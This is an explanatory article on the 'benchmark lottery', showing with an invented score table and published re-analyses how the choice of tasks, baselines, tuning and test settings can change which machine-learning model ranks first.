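# The benchmark lottery: how the choice of tasks and baselines decides which AI model looks best, and what normalised scoring can correct

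## What the benchmark lottery is

The benchmark lottery is a weakness in how machine-learning researchers compare models. A model can rank first because of the tasks, rival models and test conditions that researchers happened to use, rather than because it is better. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues at Google and DeepMind named the problem in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). They argued that many factors besides an algorithm's quality can make it seem superior to researchers, and that a method needs luck in those factors to succeed. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) applies the phrase to the finding that even modest changes in a set of tasks can produce a different winner. Oh (2026), in *Position*, draws on it to argue that papers claim more from their rankings than the evidence supports.

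### How a benchmark produces a ranking

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. A task is one test within the benchmark, such as a set of programming exercises. The metric scores a model's answers on that task, most simply as the percentage that are correct.

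Computer buyers had benchmarks before machine learning did. From 1962, published reports compared different vendors' machines on the same prototype tasks. The modern form dates from the mid-1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted a common framework for speech recognition and machine translation. It had public training data, enrolled competitors and a neutral referee who scored their entries. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces the method to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do as they please with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set.

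Testing several models on several tasks produces a score table, with one row per model and one column per task. For example, ARC Prize's *Results* page has a column for each of three reasoning tests. In November 2026 it listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 98.5%, 94.2% and 99.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.7%. Ranking the models overall requires deciding how to combine the columns. The usual choice is the plain average, which gives each model a single aggregate score, and researchers call the model with the best score "state of the art".

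Papers that introduce a new model also need a baseline, an older or simpler model to compare it with. A weak or badly tuned baseline makes any new model look good, and authors generally choose their own baselines and often run them too.

### Three models and four tasks

Take three imaginary models and an imaginary benchmark of four tasks, where each score is a percentage.

| Model | Quiz | Yes/no | Coding | Puzzle | Mean |
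|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 62 | 30 | 70 | 53.0 |
| B | 58 | 69 | 38 | 40 | 51.25 |
| C | 46 | 61 | 48 | 35 | 47.5 |

A has the highest mean score, followed by B and then C, but each model leads on at least one task. B leads on the quiz and the yes/no questions, C on coding and A on puzzles.

Suppose C's developer truthfully announces that C beats its nearest rival by ten points at coding. A reader who hears only that will probably think C is the strongest of the three, though it comes last on all the other tasks. A's developer could likewise advertise a 30-point lead on puzzles, and B's an eight-point lead on the quiz. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists this kind of selective reporting among the risks of current practice, since a few favourable tasks can make a model look strong across the board when it isn't.

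Reporting an average doesn't solve the problem if the author also chooses which tasks to include. Four tasks can form 15 different benchmarks, each using between one and four of them. A has the highest mean in all eight benchmarks that include the puzzles and in none of the other seven, where B leads in five and C in two. On the three remaining tasks together, A comes last, with a mean of 47.3 against 55.0 for B and 51.7 for C.

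The choice of baseline can also change which model looks best, even when the tasks stay the same. If B's developer leaves out A and compares B only with C, B leads by 3.75 points on the full benchmark and looks like the new state of the art.

Oh points out that a top mean shows only that a model ranks first on average. The model may not win on most tasks or lead by a meaningful margin. A has a higher mean than B, for example, but loses to B on three tasks out of four. Oh measures the size of a lead by dividing the average gap between two models by how much that gap varies from task to task. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, and A's lead over B is about 0.1.

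The raw points also aren't comparable across tasks. Somebody tossing a coin would score about 50 on the yes/no questions and zero at coding, so a score of 50 means different things in the two columns. Normalisation addresses this by rescaling each task between two fixed reference scores, but it can't determine whether the benchmark should have included puzzles.

### Where the luck comes in

The name "benchmark lottery" echoes "hardware lottery", a term that Hooker (2020) used in *The Hardware Lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For example, Charles Babbage designed his analytical engine in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it, and others rediscovered its main ideas a century later. Similarly, most of the algorithms behind neural networks existed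 decades before the field took them seriously, but ordinary processors handled the necessary matrix arithmetic badly. Researchers later found that graphics chips, built for video games, did it well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Dehghani and colleagues cite Hooker's hardware lottery as one reason researchers come to regard a method as the best. They then describe a benchmark lottery, which has four parts.

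"The Benchmark Lottery" gives the most evidence for task selection bias, the dependence of a ranking on which tasks are in the benchmark. It re-scored results from four well-known benchmarks and found that the leading models changed with the choice of tasks. It also argues that a plain average favours all-rounders, because a bad result on any one task lowers a model's average, but a specialist can still win despite mediocre results elsewhere if it has a large lead on a task where scores vary widely. In the invented table, A is the specialist, and it wins because the puzzle scores are spread over 35 points while the yes/no scores are spread over eight.

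Community pressure determines which tasks researchers use. Reviewers complain when a paper did not test on a familiar dataset or did not beat the best score on it, so authors learn to choose the datasets reviewers expect. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of GLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks. They checked by hand the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. With other, equally plausible tasks, the field might have put more effort into rival designs, though this is conjecture because nobody can rerun the history.

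Timing also matters, because what it takes to win on a benchmark depends on what others have already published. The paper calls such benchmarks "stateful". For instance, language-model builders discovered that training on a dataset called MNLI beforehand was necessary for strong results on two other tasks, and the practice became standard. Later models can use the same tricks if their design allows it, but an unfamiliar kind of model that can't use them starts at a disadvantage, regardless of its merits.

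Repeated use of one test set can also inflate scores. In theory, a designer who exploits the published results of earlier models can gain a spurious advantage of the order of √(i/N), where N is the number of test questions and i is the number of models tested so far. With 10,000 questions and 100 models, that is 0.1, or roughly ten percentage points. However, Dehghani and colleagues cite studies of image-recognition tests and of competitions on the Kaggle website that found little of this overfitting in practice.

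"The Benchmark Lottery" uses the term "rigging the lottery" for cases where a field has no agreed test and researchers can fit the test to the model. The paper allows that they may do this without knowing. One of its examples is research on recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to watch or buy. Different papers split the same data differently and report different metrics, and in one case the ranking of the same methods changed when the metric did.

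Developers can dispute a ranking even when a benchmark has an official set-up. This happened in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up because the test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reran the test with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, then announced that Sol had beaten Opus 5.

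OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defends the change by saying that the company trains and deploys its models this way. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to opposite rankings of the two models. The gap has not gone away with stronger models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests.

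### Contamination and sampling noise

Contamination is a different problem with benchmarks that is easy to confuse with the lottery. It means that test questions, or near copies of them, were in a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. Even if A, B and C all had clean training data, the winner would still depend on the puzzles.

Contamination doesn't necessarily change a ranking either. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, point out that if every model has memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. The ranking can change when some models benefit more than others. If leaked questions gave B alone eight extra points on the quiz, its mean would rise to 53.25 and it would overtake A.

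To see how often this happens, Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original questions and again on paraphrases, which a model could not have memorised word for word. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical order, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect serious cheating. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model that they knew had trained on the test questions fell 17 places when the wording changed. But the 47 models are old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the method can miss memorisation that later reinforcement learning has concealed, so the result may not hold for the reasoning models of 2026.

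Sampling noise is chance variation in which questions a task contains and which answers a model gives. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. In Wang's simple example of data noise, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The number right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of two questions is no evidence that the second model is better.

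Adding questions reduces this kind of noise: with 10,000 questions, the standard deviation falls from five percentage points to half a point. It doesn't fix the lottery, since a longer puzzle test would only make it more certain that A is good at puzzles. Dehghani and colleagues also apply the lottery metaphor to noise. They remark that if researchers keep comparing single runs of two equally good models, one will eventually "win", much as anyone wins a lottery after buying enough tickets. They distinguish this from the statefulness of benchmarks.

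Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't reliably average out the lottery in the way that adding questions to a task averages out sampling noise. It would if somebody drew the tasks independently from a well-defined population, but nobody does. Raji and colleagues describe the collections in supposedly general benchmarks as "samples of convenience", put together from whatever the developers had to hand, so ten more tasks of a similar kind would mostly repeat the same bias.

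### Rival models and overall progress

The choice of tasks can change which of two models ranks higher only if each beats the other on at least one task. Suppose a newer model, D, scored 75, 80, 60 and 85 on the four tasks in the table. It would lead on every task, so it would have the highest mean on all 15 possible benchmarks. The benchmark lottery therefore doesn't imply that progress in AI is an illusion.

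Successive generations of real models often look like D. Claude Opus 5, in the version that ARC Prize tested on all three of its benchmarks in July 2026, scored 97.5%, 88.3% and 30.2%. By November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.7%. Some of the rise on the third benchmark may come from different test software, given how much the software mattered for GPT-6 Astra, but all three scores rose.

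Developers might be inflating the whole trend by working towards the benchmarks they like to publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of this by separating benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had publicly reported a score from those on which none had. Estimates of the models' capabilities did not differ much more between these two groups than between groups drawn at random. The comparison therefore found no significant evidence of inflation, though it was crude because a single published score was enough to put a benchmark in the first group. Still, large and general inflation should have produced a detectable difference.

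In an essay with the same title as his book, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt observes that the ranking of image-recognition models on one dataset largely carried over to others, even though their scores did not. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, and argues that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. But he doesn't extend this confidence to the multi-task benchmarks now used to test language models. On popular ones, adding some weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

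## Re-scoring published results with different tasks

Researchers can look for task selection bias without running new experiments. They take a published score table, average each model's scores over a subset of the tasks and rank the models again, then repeat this with other subsets. A table with n tasks contains 2ⁿ − 1 possible benchmarks, so eight tasks give 255 and nineteen give more than half a million. The scores stay the same, so any change in the ranking must come from the choice of tasks.

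Studies can report the outcome by counting the different winners or by comparing whole rankings with a rank correlation. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Adding one and halving gives the share of pairs in the same order, so a correlation of 0.6 means that the two rankings agree on four pairs out of five.

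In the invented four-task benchmark, the overall order was A, B, C. Ranking the models by the puzzles alone gives the same order, a correlation of 1, and ranking them by coding reverses it, a correlation of −1. The quiz and the yes/no questions each put B ahead of A but leave C last, so they match the overall ranking on two of the three pairs, and each has a correlation of 1/3. The four correlations average 1/6.

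### The 2021 re-analyses

Dehghani and colleagues applied this method to four benchmarks. The percentages below convert their average correlations into shares of model pairs.

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Mean Kendall correlation, single task vs overall score | Pairs in the same order | Different winners on single tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | about 55 | 8 | 0.65 | 82% | 6 |
| VTAB | 32 | 19 | 0.60 | 80% | 12 |
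| Long Range Arena | 11 | 5 | – | – | 4 |
| RL Unplugged, Atari games | 7 | 46 | 0.49 | 75% | – |
| RL Unplugged, DM Control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 | 77% | – |

SuperGLUE is a harder successor to the GLUE language benchmark. Ranking 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-threes. The number of top-threes overstates how much the rankings differed, because swapping second and third place apparently counts as a new top-three. Many of the models were also small variations on the same Transformer design, so they had similar abilities.

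In a smaller comparison of about ten models on SuperGLUE, the Switch Transformer came first on all eight tasks together, but the Universal Transformer won on a pronoun task alone and a mixture-of-experts model won on a word-meaning task alone. Three of the designs never reached the top five in any of the task combinations that the paper lists, so the choice of tasks mostly helps models that are already among the leaders. Dehghani and colleagues accept that the models don't have equal odds and that benchmark suites are fairly good at filtering out designs that do badly on most tasks.

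VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, tests how well an image model adapts to new tasks from a few examples. Its 19 tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and questions about the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains. A different model scored best in each group. Some individual tasks correlated negatively with the overall score, including one that required models to judge distance in computer-drawn scenes.

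Across the 171 possible pairs of VTAB tasks, 20 of the 32 models came first at least once. Dehghani and colleagues concede that 20 out of 171 is a small proportion, but they point out that each of those 20 models was the best choice for somebody. But the number of winners doesn't show how often each one won. One model could have won 152 pairs and the other 19 one pair each.

For Long Range Arena, which tests Transformer variants on long inputs, the appendix lists the top three models for 26 of the 31 possible combinations of tasks. Seven models come first at least once. BigBird, the overall winner, is the kind of all-rounder that a plain average favours, and it comes first in nine of the 26. It doesn't win any single task, and it reaches the top three on only one, document retrieval.

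RL Unplugged covers offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act only from recorded data. Dehghani and colleagues chose it because results in ordinary reinforcement learning vary a lot between runs, which makes the effect of the tasks harder to see. The rankings still agreed less here than on the other benchmarks. The seven methods form 21 pairs, and on an average Atari game about five of those pairs were in the opposite order to the overall score.

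Two opposing effects distort these correlations. Each task is part of the overall score it is compared with, which raises the correlation, especially when there are few tasks. Sampling noise in the scores lowers it. Re-scoring treats every published score as exact, so it can't distinguish a model that is better at a task from one that scored higher by chance on the questions used.

### How many methods can come first

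In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of table to ask how many of the competing methods an author could present as the best. Time series forecasting means predicting the next values in a sequence, such as monthly sales. Papers that introduce a forecasting method typically test it on only three to six datasets.

Roque and colleagues produced their own scores for 13 forecasting methods, seven of them classical statistical techniques and six neural networks. They say they used 13 datasets, although their table lists 14. They measured each forecast's error as a percentage of the average size of the forecast and the true value, then looked for the groups of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

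With three well-chosen datasets, an author could present any one of seven methods out of 13 (54%) as the best, and any one of twelve (92%) as among the top three. With four datasets, the figures were six (46%) and ten (77%). Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. However, even with six datasets, an author could still place 77% of the methods in the top three.

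Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, each ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Even so, choosing the right five datasets could put Informer first, and choosing the right six could put TCN first. ETS, a classical method, was much steadier and shared the best median rank, although it came twelfth on one dataset.

The 46% is the share of methods that win on at least one group of four datasets, not the probability that a method wins. Six methods meet that condition, but there are at least 715 possible groups. Similarly, 100% of the models in the invented benchmark "could be best", because each of the three comes first on some pair of the four tasks. But if the two tasks were drawn at random, C would win only one time in six.

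Roque and colleagues define cherry-picking as a "deliberate or random" choice of a few datasets that may not be representative, so the term also covers an honest author who uses whatever is convenient. For example, Informer's creators released a new group of datasets, called ETT, along with their method, and the papers on two later methods also used them. Informer's creators therefore helped decide how the field would judge later methods, even if no one acted in bad faith.

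### Changing the mixture of questions

Task selection also happens inside a benchmark, since a single test can contain questions on many subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A language model labelled each question by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it concerns a particular culture. About 87% of its subject labels were correct on a validation set.

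The labels show that tests with similar names or aims can have quite different contents. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a widely used English knowledge test, while 76% of its Korean counterpart is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that ranks several places lower on the Korean test may be worse at Korean or just at those technical subjects.

BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 33,000 of its English questions. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that ranked higher on the science questions ranked lower on the art and sports questions. That corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.41, lower than any of the 2021 averages, although those compared rankings on part of a benchmark with rankings on the whole, and this compares rankings on two parts. The median gap between a model's best and worst subject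 rankings was five places.

A second experiment kept all the subjects and changed only their proportions. The researchers repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the proportions of two popular evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. On average, a model's English score moved by 3.4 percentage points between the four methods, and just over half of the comparisons showed a statistically significant shift in a model's rank. The overall order of the leaderboard stayed mostly the same. This test is more realistic than deleting columns, since a sensible evaluator might use any of the four mixtures, and its effects are milder.

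Some of these changes in ranking are useful. The larger Qwen3-Next-80B led on the balanced set, but Qwen3-30B did best when the researchers selected questions to suit a legal chatbot. Someone building such a chatbot wants the ranking to reflect those questions. Luck affects the conclusion when a reader takes the winner on an arbitrary mixture of questions to be the best model in general.

### Smaller tests for AI agents

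Much of the newest evidence comes from researchers trying to make testing cheaper. AI agents are expensive to test because they work through many steps and use tools. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of one run at $163, and the highest at $1,600, on a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software. If a small subset of tasks gave the same ranking as the full test, evaluators could skip the rest.

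In this research, a "task" is usually a single problem that the agent solves or fails, closer to one question than to a whole benchmark. Choosing a subset of tasks therefore changes both what the test covers and how much sampling noise is in the scores.

Ndzomga compared random subsets of problems with subsets chosen by a simple rule, which keeps the problems that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Problems that everyone or nobody solves can't separate the agents. The table shows how well the resulting rankings matched the full ones on five of the eight benchmarks. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the agents' positions and usually gives higher numbers than Kendall's for the same disagreement.

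| Benchmark | Problems kept | Random subsets, average | Random, worst | Random, best | Medium-difficulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Verified (small) | 20 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.36 | −0.19 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

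On Terminal-Bench, agents rank much the same whichever problems an evaluator keeps. On Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, the ranking from one random subset of 86 problems had a correlation of only 0.54 with the full ranking, while another subset's had 0.96. Part of the reason is that Terminal-Bench's problems tend to favour the same agents, while success on one Mind2Web problem barely predicts success on another. SciCode's worst subset had a slightly negative correlation with the full ranking, but it contained only four problems, too few for most people to trust the result.

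The worst cases are the extremes of 100 random draws in each of several experiments, so an evaluator who draws one subset will usually do better. An author who drew many subsets could pick a favourable one from the whole range to publish. Keeping only the hardest problems was the worst strategy, with an average correlation of 0.64, because most agents failed all of them.

Other studies have found subsets of tasks that reproduce the full ranking well. *cua-speedrun* (2026) chose 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of using a computer, and checked them on models that had not been used to choose them. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.98, equivalent to one pair of neighbours swapping places in a ranking of nine models. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on building data dashboards, and 300 random samples of 100 tasks all had the same winner and the same top three as the full benchmark.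 That is an easy test to pass, because each sample contains most of the benchmark's 120 tasks. With 25 tasks, the average Kendall correlation was 0.81, still well above the 2021 figures.

### Why the winner is less stable than the ranking

Whether a ranking stays the same depends heavily on how far apart the models' scores are. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined very small subsets of standard language tests. Among models of similar size (six to eight billion parameters), about a third of the comparisons involved differences too small for the subset to preserve reliably. Between small models and models roughly ten times larger, 7% did.

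Models are usually closest at the top of a leaderboard, so a subset of tasks can reproduce almost the whole ranking and still get the winner wrong. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* contains an example, though the paper doesn't draw attention to it. The researchers looked for small groups of datasets that would preserve the rankings from large benchmarks, using only descriptions of the datasets and none of the models' results. Five datasets chosen from 112 for time-series classification produced a ranking of 35 methods that had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking.

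They also tried 57 language tasks with 31 models. One strategy was to add datasets as unlike the previous ones as possible. Averaged over subsets of two to 20 datasets, its correlation with the full ranking was about 0.96, against 0.93 for random choice. The paper also reports mean reciprocal rank, which in its usual form is 1 if the true best model comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On that measure the same strategy averaged about 0.44 and random choice about 0.64, so it was worse at finding the best model even though it preserved the overall ranking better.

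The benefit of careful selection also varies by field. For the time series and language tasks, a typical strategy needed five or six datasets to reach an average correlation of 0.9, and 11 or 12 to be confident of reaching it. For recommender systems, a typical strategy needed 15 of the 30 datasets to reach that average, and no strategy could reach 0.9 with confidence using 20. Random selection preserved the order as well as any other strategy did.

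In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much sampling noise alone could change the top places on SWE-bench Verified, using the results of 173 entries on its 500 problems as of February 2026. They ranked all the entries on 268 problems drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and did this 5,000 times. The two entries tied for first place, with 79.2%, came first in about 30% and 29% of the draws, while the third-placed entry, with 78.8%, came first in 26%. Thirteen entries had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks and were placed together in the top group.

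Each draw was smaller than the real benchmark, which makes the leaders look somewhat less secure than they are. But the conclusion draws on 14 benchmarks, and in 12 of them Xu and colleagues found more than one model in the top group. They also estimate that the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified are about 0.9 percentage points too high, because a top score usually reflects some luck. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

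Some of the rank changes in the earlier studies must therefore be noise among models with similar scores. The differences BenchHub found between science and art rankings are harder to explain by noise because BenchHub used so many questions, though noise could still have reversed the order of some of the closest pairs.

### A ranking that survived a new dataset

The strongest evidence against a benchmark lottery comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the field's main benchmark during the 2010s, and researchers designed many well-known neural networks to do well on it. If the choice of benchmark decides which designs score best, a very different dataset should favour different designs.

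Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as the standard ImageNet competition set, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, but none of the same categories. ImageNot's categories are deliberately arbitrary, whereas ImageNet's include 147 kinds of dog. Software chose the images from a huge web crawl by their captions, and no human checked the labels, so many are wrong.

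Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022. They gave each design the same budget for tuning and training and adjusted the same few settings. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The improvements from one design to the next were also similar in size, although accuracy was roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

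This is good evidence that the main advances of that decade did not depend on one dataset. It is a weaker test of the lottery that Dehghani and colleagues describe, because ImageNot changes the pictures but keeps the type of task, the number of categories and the amount of data, whereas VTAB moves from photographs to medical scans and distance judgements. The nine designs were also chosen for their influence, and many had large performance gaps between them. Tuning every model in the same way may also explain part of the agreement, because it can make rankings disagree less.

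Earlier work on image models fits this interpretation. Salaudeen and Hardt cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues that also trained models from scratch on other image datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the other datasets well, but the model rankings did not fully hold on some smaller and older ones.

Even a near-copy of a benchmark can change the winner when the leaders are close. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure. On one version of the new test, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place. But the top two, which had both scored 96.2% on the original, swapped places, with the former leader scoring 95.6% and the former runner-up 95.7%.

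### What authors could do and what they actually do

Re-scoring shows how much an author could gain by choosing tasks selectively, but not how often authors do so. To exploit the freedom Roque and colleagues found, an author would need results on all the datasets before deciding which to publish, and many authors never run that many tests. A finished score table contains only reported results, so finding out what developers leave out also requires evidence of what they tested.

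The method also counts every combination of tasks equally, including many that no reviewer would accept, such as two of VTAB's 19 tasks as evidence of general ability in vision. The 20 different winners on such pairs therefore overstate the practical danger. But re-scoring also leaves out some of an author's real advantages. It keeps every score fixed, whereas an author who knows which four datasets will appear in the paper can spend months improving a model on them.

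This method is also hard to apply to the claims that most people see, because it needs a score for every model on every task, and developers' announcements rarely provide that. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark. For most combinations of benchmarks, there is no way to tell how the missing models would have ranked.

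Lin and Lin tested whether a wider choice of benchmarks gives a more dependable ranking. They estimated each model's overall ability first from ten well-known benchmarks and then from every suitable one, and checked how well each ranking predicted the order of the same models on benchmarks they had set aside. The average Spearman correlation was 0.80 with the ten benchmarks and 0.84 with the wider set.

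## Re-running comparisons under equal conditions

Re-scoring can't reveal that a study measured one of its models badly. In the invented four-task benchmark, A leads B by 1.75 points on average. Suppose B's developer runs the comparison with a limit on answer length that cuts off some of A's longer puzzle solutions, so that A scores 60 on the puzzles instead of 70. A's mean then falls to 50.5, and B comes first.

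A is then a lucky baseline, meaning that it scored below its real ability and so makes B look better. Fixed reference models would stop B's developer from picking a weak baseline, but somebody would still have to run both models again to correct a bad measurement.

### How a baseline becomes lucky

Uneven tuning is one cause of unfair comparisons. Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model). They have a strong incentive to tune their own method carefully but much less incentive to tune the method they compare it with, and they may copy that method's settings from an older paper.

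Faulty testing can have the same effect. The test software might cut answers short, fail to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format or leave out instructions that the model needs. Training and answering also both involve random choices, which are determined by a number called the random seed, so a baseline run only once may have scored poorly by chance.

A baseline may also have had less training on the kind of task in the test. This is different from contamination, since a model can be trained on multiple-choice science questions that don't include the ones in the test.

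To check whether a baseline favoured the new method, researchers run the old and new methods on the same data with the same code, put equal effort into tuning each, repeat the runs with several seeds and compare the averages. If the new method's lead shrinks, the original conditions probably produced part of it. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues found that a decade of reported gains in document search had not accumulated, and they blamed weak baselines. In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues found that most claimed progress in metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are, disappeared in a fair comparison.

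### Tuning the standard optimiser

An optimiser adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, during training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, and many papers have claimed that a replacement is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that AdamW had been poorly tuned in some of these papers. They took a recipe that several of the papers had used for a model with 100 million parameters and changed only the learning rate. This made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for all of a claimed twofold speedup.

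They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers by the same procedure. Starting from settings close to those in the paper that introduced each optimiser, they tried a list of values for one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change did. They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. For most larger runs they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters they predicted the best values from a fitted formula. When they checked the formula against a full search for AdamW, the two losses differed by no more than 0.003.

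The speed-up is the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the rival optimiser needs. No rival's speed-up exceeded about 1.4. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up had fallen to about 1.1 and no longer led to better results on other tests. Across ten of these tests, a model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%, and one trained with Muon, among the strongest rivals, averaged 66.98%.

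Soap, another rival, supports the explanation. Its creators were among the few who had searched separately for AdamW's best settings, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 was the closest to the re-run's result.

The new optimisers can still be useful, since even a 1.1-fold speed-up saves about 9% of the training data. Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train its large Kimi K2 model. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at seven billion parameters, but they extrapolated this from much smaller models.

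There was a similar case earlier in optimiser research. The creators of LAMB claimed that it outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, at training the language model BERT on very large batches of text. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that a better-tuned Adam reached a lower loss than LAMB at one of those batch sizes (1.277 against 1.342), although differences in the code probably also helped.

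### One learning rate for every method

Giving every method the same settings favours whichever method the settings happen to suit. In the optimiser study, for example, the best strength for weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for a rival called Lion.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) investigated the problem in research on LoRA, a method that adapts a language model with little compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Of 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the added matrices together.

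Lee and colleagues re-ran plain LoRA and nine of the improved versions. In one mathematics experiment, they varied the learning rate about a thousandfold and averaged three training runs at each value. The best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, and the top two differed by 0.02 points. Across four types of task and models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the methods' best scores stayed within 1–2% of each other.

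However, those best scores came at different learning rates. PiSSA, a version of LoRA, needed a rate about ten times lower than plain LoRA. An author who ran both at PiSSA's best rate would find PiSSA better, even though plain LoRA could have matched it at its own best rate.

The best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to how sharply the loss curves around the model's current parameters. PiSSA starts training at a point where the loss curves more sharply, so its best rate tends to be lower. Plain LoRA is also particularly weak at low rates because one of its two added matrices starts at zero, and the other can't begin to learn until that changes, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains.

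### Design differences that authors don't mention

Equal tuning doesn't help if the methods differ in ways that the comparison ignores. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues make this argument about time series forecasting in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a position paper for ICML 2026. For example, some models have "local" parameters for each individual series, such as one customer's electricity use, as well as parameters that all the series share. Authors often don't mention whether their model has local parameters, and readers can find out only from the code.

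The re-run used the same data splits and inputs for every model and averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows the mean squared error of two models on electricity use, where lower is better.

| Model | With local parameters | Without local parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 |

TimeMixer's original design includes local parameters, while iTransformer's does not. Comparing the original designs therefore puts TimeMixer slightly ahead, 0.151 to 0.154, but iTransformer wins when both models have local parameters and when neither does.

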